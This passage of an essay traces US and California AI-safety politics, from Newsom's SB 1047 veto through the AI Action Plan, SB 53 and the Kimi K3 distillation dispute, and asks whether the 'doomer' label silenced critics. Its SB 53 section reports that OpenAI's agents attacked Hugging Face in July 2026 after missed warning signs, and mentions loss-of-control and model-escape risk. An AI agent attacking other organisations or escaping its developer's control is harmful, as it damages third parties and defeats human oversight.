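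Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI was developing. The worry about small models was reasonable because computing was quickly getting cheaper, but it was an odd reason to leave the large ones unregulated. Astral Codex Ten observed that neither side had asked him to regulate small models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

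A milder version of the dismissal seems to have reached Newsom. Twelve days before the veto, he told a conference that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). In his veto message, he praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", words that Lofgren had used in August, though the match could be a coincidence. At the same conference, he said that many people, including AI's strongest promoters, shared some of the "more extreme concerns", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

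Other explanations for the veto have at least as much support. Newsom told the conference that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose that. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and Fortune (2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry". Astral Codex Ten gave much of the credit to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, but its account relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. Public opinion is a poor explanation, since Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Newsom probably had enough reasons to veto the bill without the science fiction framing, though talk of hypothetical risks may have made the decision easier to defend.

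The campaign had a clearer effect on whose views got attention. In December 2024, Casado said that a venture capitalist should not lead the debate about regulation, but that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Lofgren, had asked Newsom for a veto. Astral Codex Ten notes that their letter cited Li's article, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. On the day of the veto, Newsom chose Li to help lead a group that would advise him on new rules. Li, who had not called the danger fiction, was therefore the critic with the most visible influence on politicians.

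Other opponents nevertheless treated the veto as a victory over doomers. Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024). Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) that the bill's supporters had used "science fiction narratives" to advance their agendas. He quoted Newsom's call for evidence but left out that Newsom agreed with Wiener about catastrophe.

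### Vance, the AI Action Plan and Meta

The dismissal became much more prominent in federal policy after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that established companies might want safety rules for their own benefit, which is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers.

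In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models. It stated that such models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". A few weeks later Sacks, who co-wrote the plan, wrote that doomers had been wrong, and he welcomed the spread of open models (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). According to a summary by getAbstract, Casado and Midha described the plan on a podcast as the end of a climate of fear.

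The plan itself was less dismissive than that suggests. It did not mention extinction, but it directed federal agencies to test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, to tighten checks on people who order synthetic DNA, and to fund research on controlling AI.

Party politics and China explain much of the change. Before the election, the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, partly because Republicans thought it imposed left-wing ideas. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that rivalled leading American ones, which gave the US government a strategic reason to want American open models. Senators were less hostile to regulation than the White House, and that July they voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years.

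A week after the Action Plan appeared, Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights, became more cautious. Zuckerberg, who had called open source the path forward a year earlier, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was still calling such fears premature. Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best models closed, since it was spending heavily on researchers and computing, and competitors could build on whatever it gave away.

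### SB 53 and its first test

Newsom's veto only delayed regulation in California. The expert group that Li helped lead reported in June 2025 that powerful AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm without proper safeguards. Senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which his office described as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

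California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, but it does cover loss of control, an idea LeCun and Midha had dismissed a year before it became law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control in a way that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

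OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener told the site that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said of people who had called the risks science fiction.

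He may be right about the coverage. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That deadline would have done little to speed up news of the attack itself, since OpenAI told the public within about two days of tracing it. Audits might have mattered more. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored the bill, argued that compulsory audits could have led to better precautions. OpenAI's staff had missed warning signs since May, though an auditor who visited once a year could have missed them too.

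Wiener's claim of vindication goes too far, because the attack killed nobody and is little evidence of whether AI could kill people. He was also running for Congress, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight members of Congress, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wanted a federal regulator. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now called for a stronger SB 53.

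### Kimi K3 and national security

US officials came closest to restricting open weights over alleged improper distillation, not the risk of extinction. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in a post that the government had evidence Moonshot had built it by improperly distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that did this. Kratsios's post stirred concern about a US ban on open-weight models, and China threatened to retaliate against any penalties, according to ChinaTechNews's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

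Open-model advocates were in an awkward position because officials were now citing China as a reason to restrict some open models. In 2023 Casado had cited competition with China as a reason to leave such models alone, and a16z had used the same argument against SB 1047. Dismissing extinction as science fiction did not address the accusation of copying, so advocates relied mainly on economic arguments. The head of a lobby group for nearly 200 start-ups told Bloomberg Television that a ban would be "an existential threat" to hundreds of companies that used open models.

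Shepard noted that the companies that signed the industry letter did not mention China either, and instead appealed to American leadership in AI. Anthropic opposed a ban too but wanted compulsory testing, as did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee. Bessent was also helping to plan an independent regulator to vet AI models. The administration had mocked talk of safety, but was now considering something close to the licensing that Ng had attacked in 2023. Its officials were considering it because they were concerned about China and cyberattacks, not because they accepted the doomers' view of extinction.

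Chinese models remained available online despite the dispute, and a newer version of Kimi was the best open model in December 2026. When Mission Local published its report in September, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Wiener had stopped short of asking for a complete pause, saying that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone could already download and modify many models. The release of open weights, rather than arguments about science fiction, had changed his view of what a law could achieve.

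### Did the label silence anyone?

Supporters of SB 1047 were careful to talk about catastrophes short of extinction. Wiener and two of the bill's sponsors told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes that would leave most people alive. Bengio and Hinton had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but in their 2024 letter to California's leaders they wrote about attacks on infrastructure and dangerous weapons. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees published in July 2026, did not mention extinction either.

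The word "doomer" may have encouraged this caution. The newsletter From the New World, for example, called SB 1047 "a microcosm of Doomer influence". But supporters also had a practical reason not to write about extinction, because the bill defined harm as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Opponents also adjusted their language to suit their audiences. Midha mentioned Skynet to start-up founders, while his firm's lawyer wrote to a senator about interstate commerce.

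No published study seems to have measured whether the label "doomer" made people less willing to speak. The best evidence of a deterrent is Critch and Krueger's remark, made before the label was used in AI, that sensational press coverage had put some academics off the subject. Since then, many people have spoken despite the risk of being called doomers. VentureBeat reported that employees of leading AI companies sent Newsom a letter in September 2024 urging him to sign SB 1047, which Hinton also supported. Two years later, Hubinger publicly warned of extinction while still working at Anthropic.

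The label may still have deterred some people, since those who kept quiet would not appear among these examples. Senior researchers such as Hinton also have less to lose than a doctoral student looking for a job or a legislator who needs technology companies' donations. Researchers could confidentially survey such students and legislators about whether they had avoided the subject and why.
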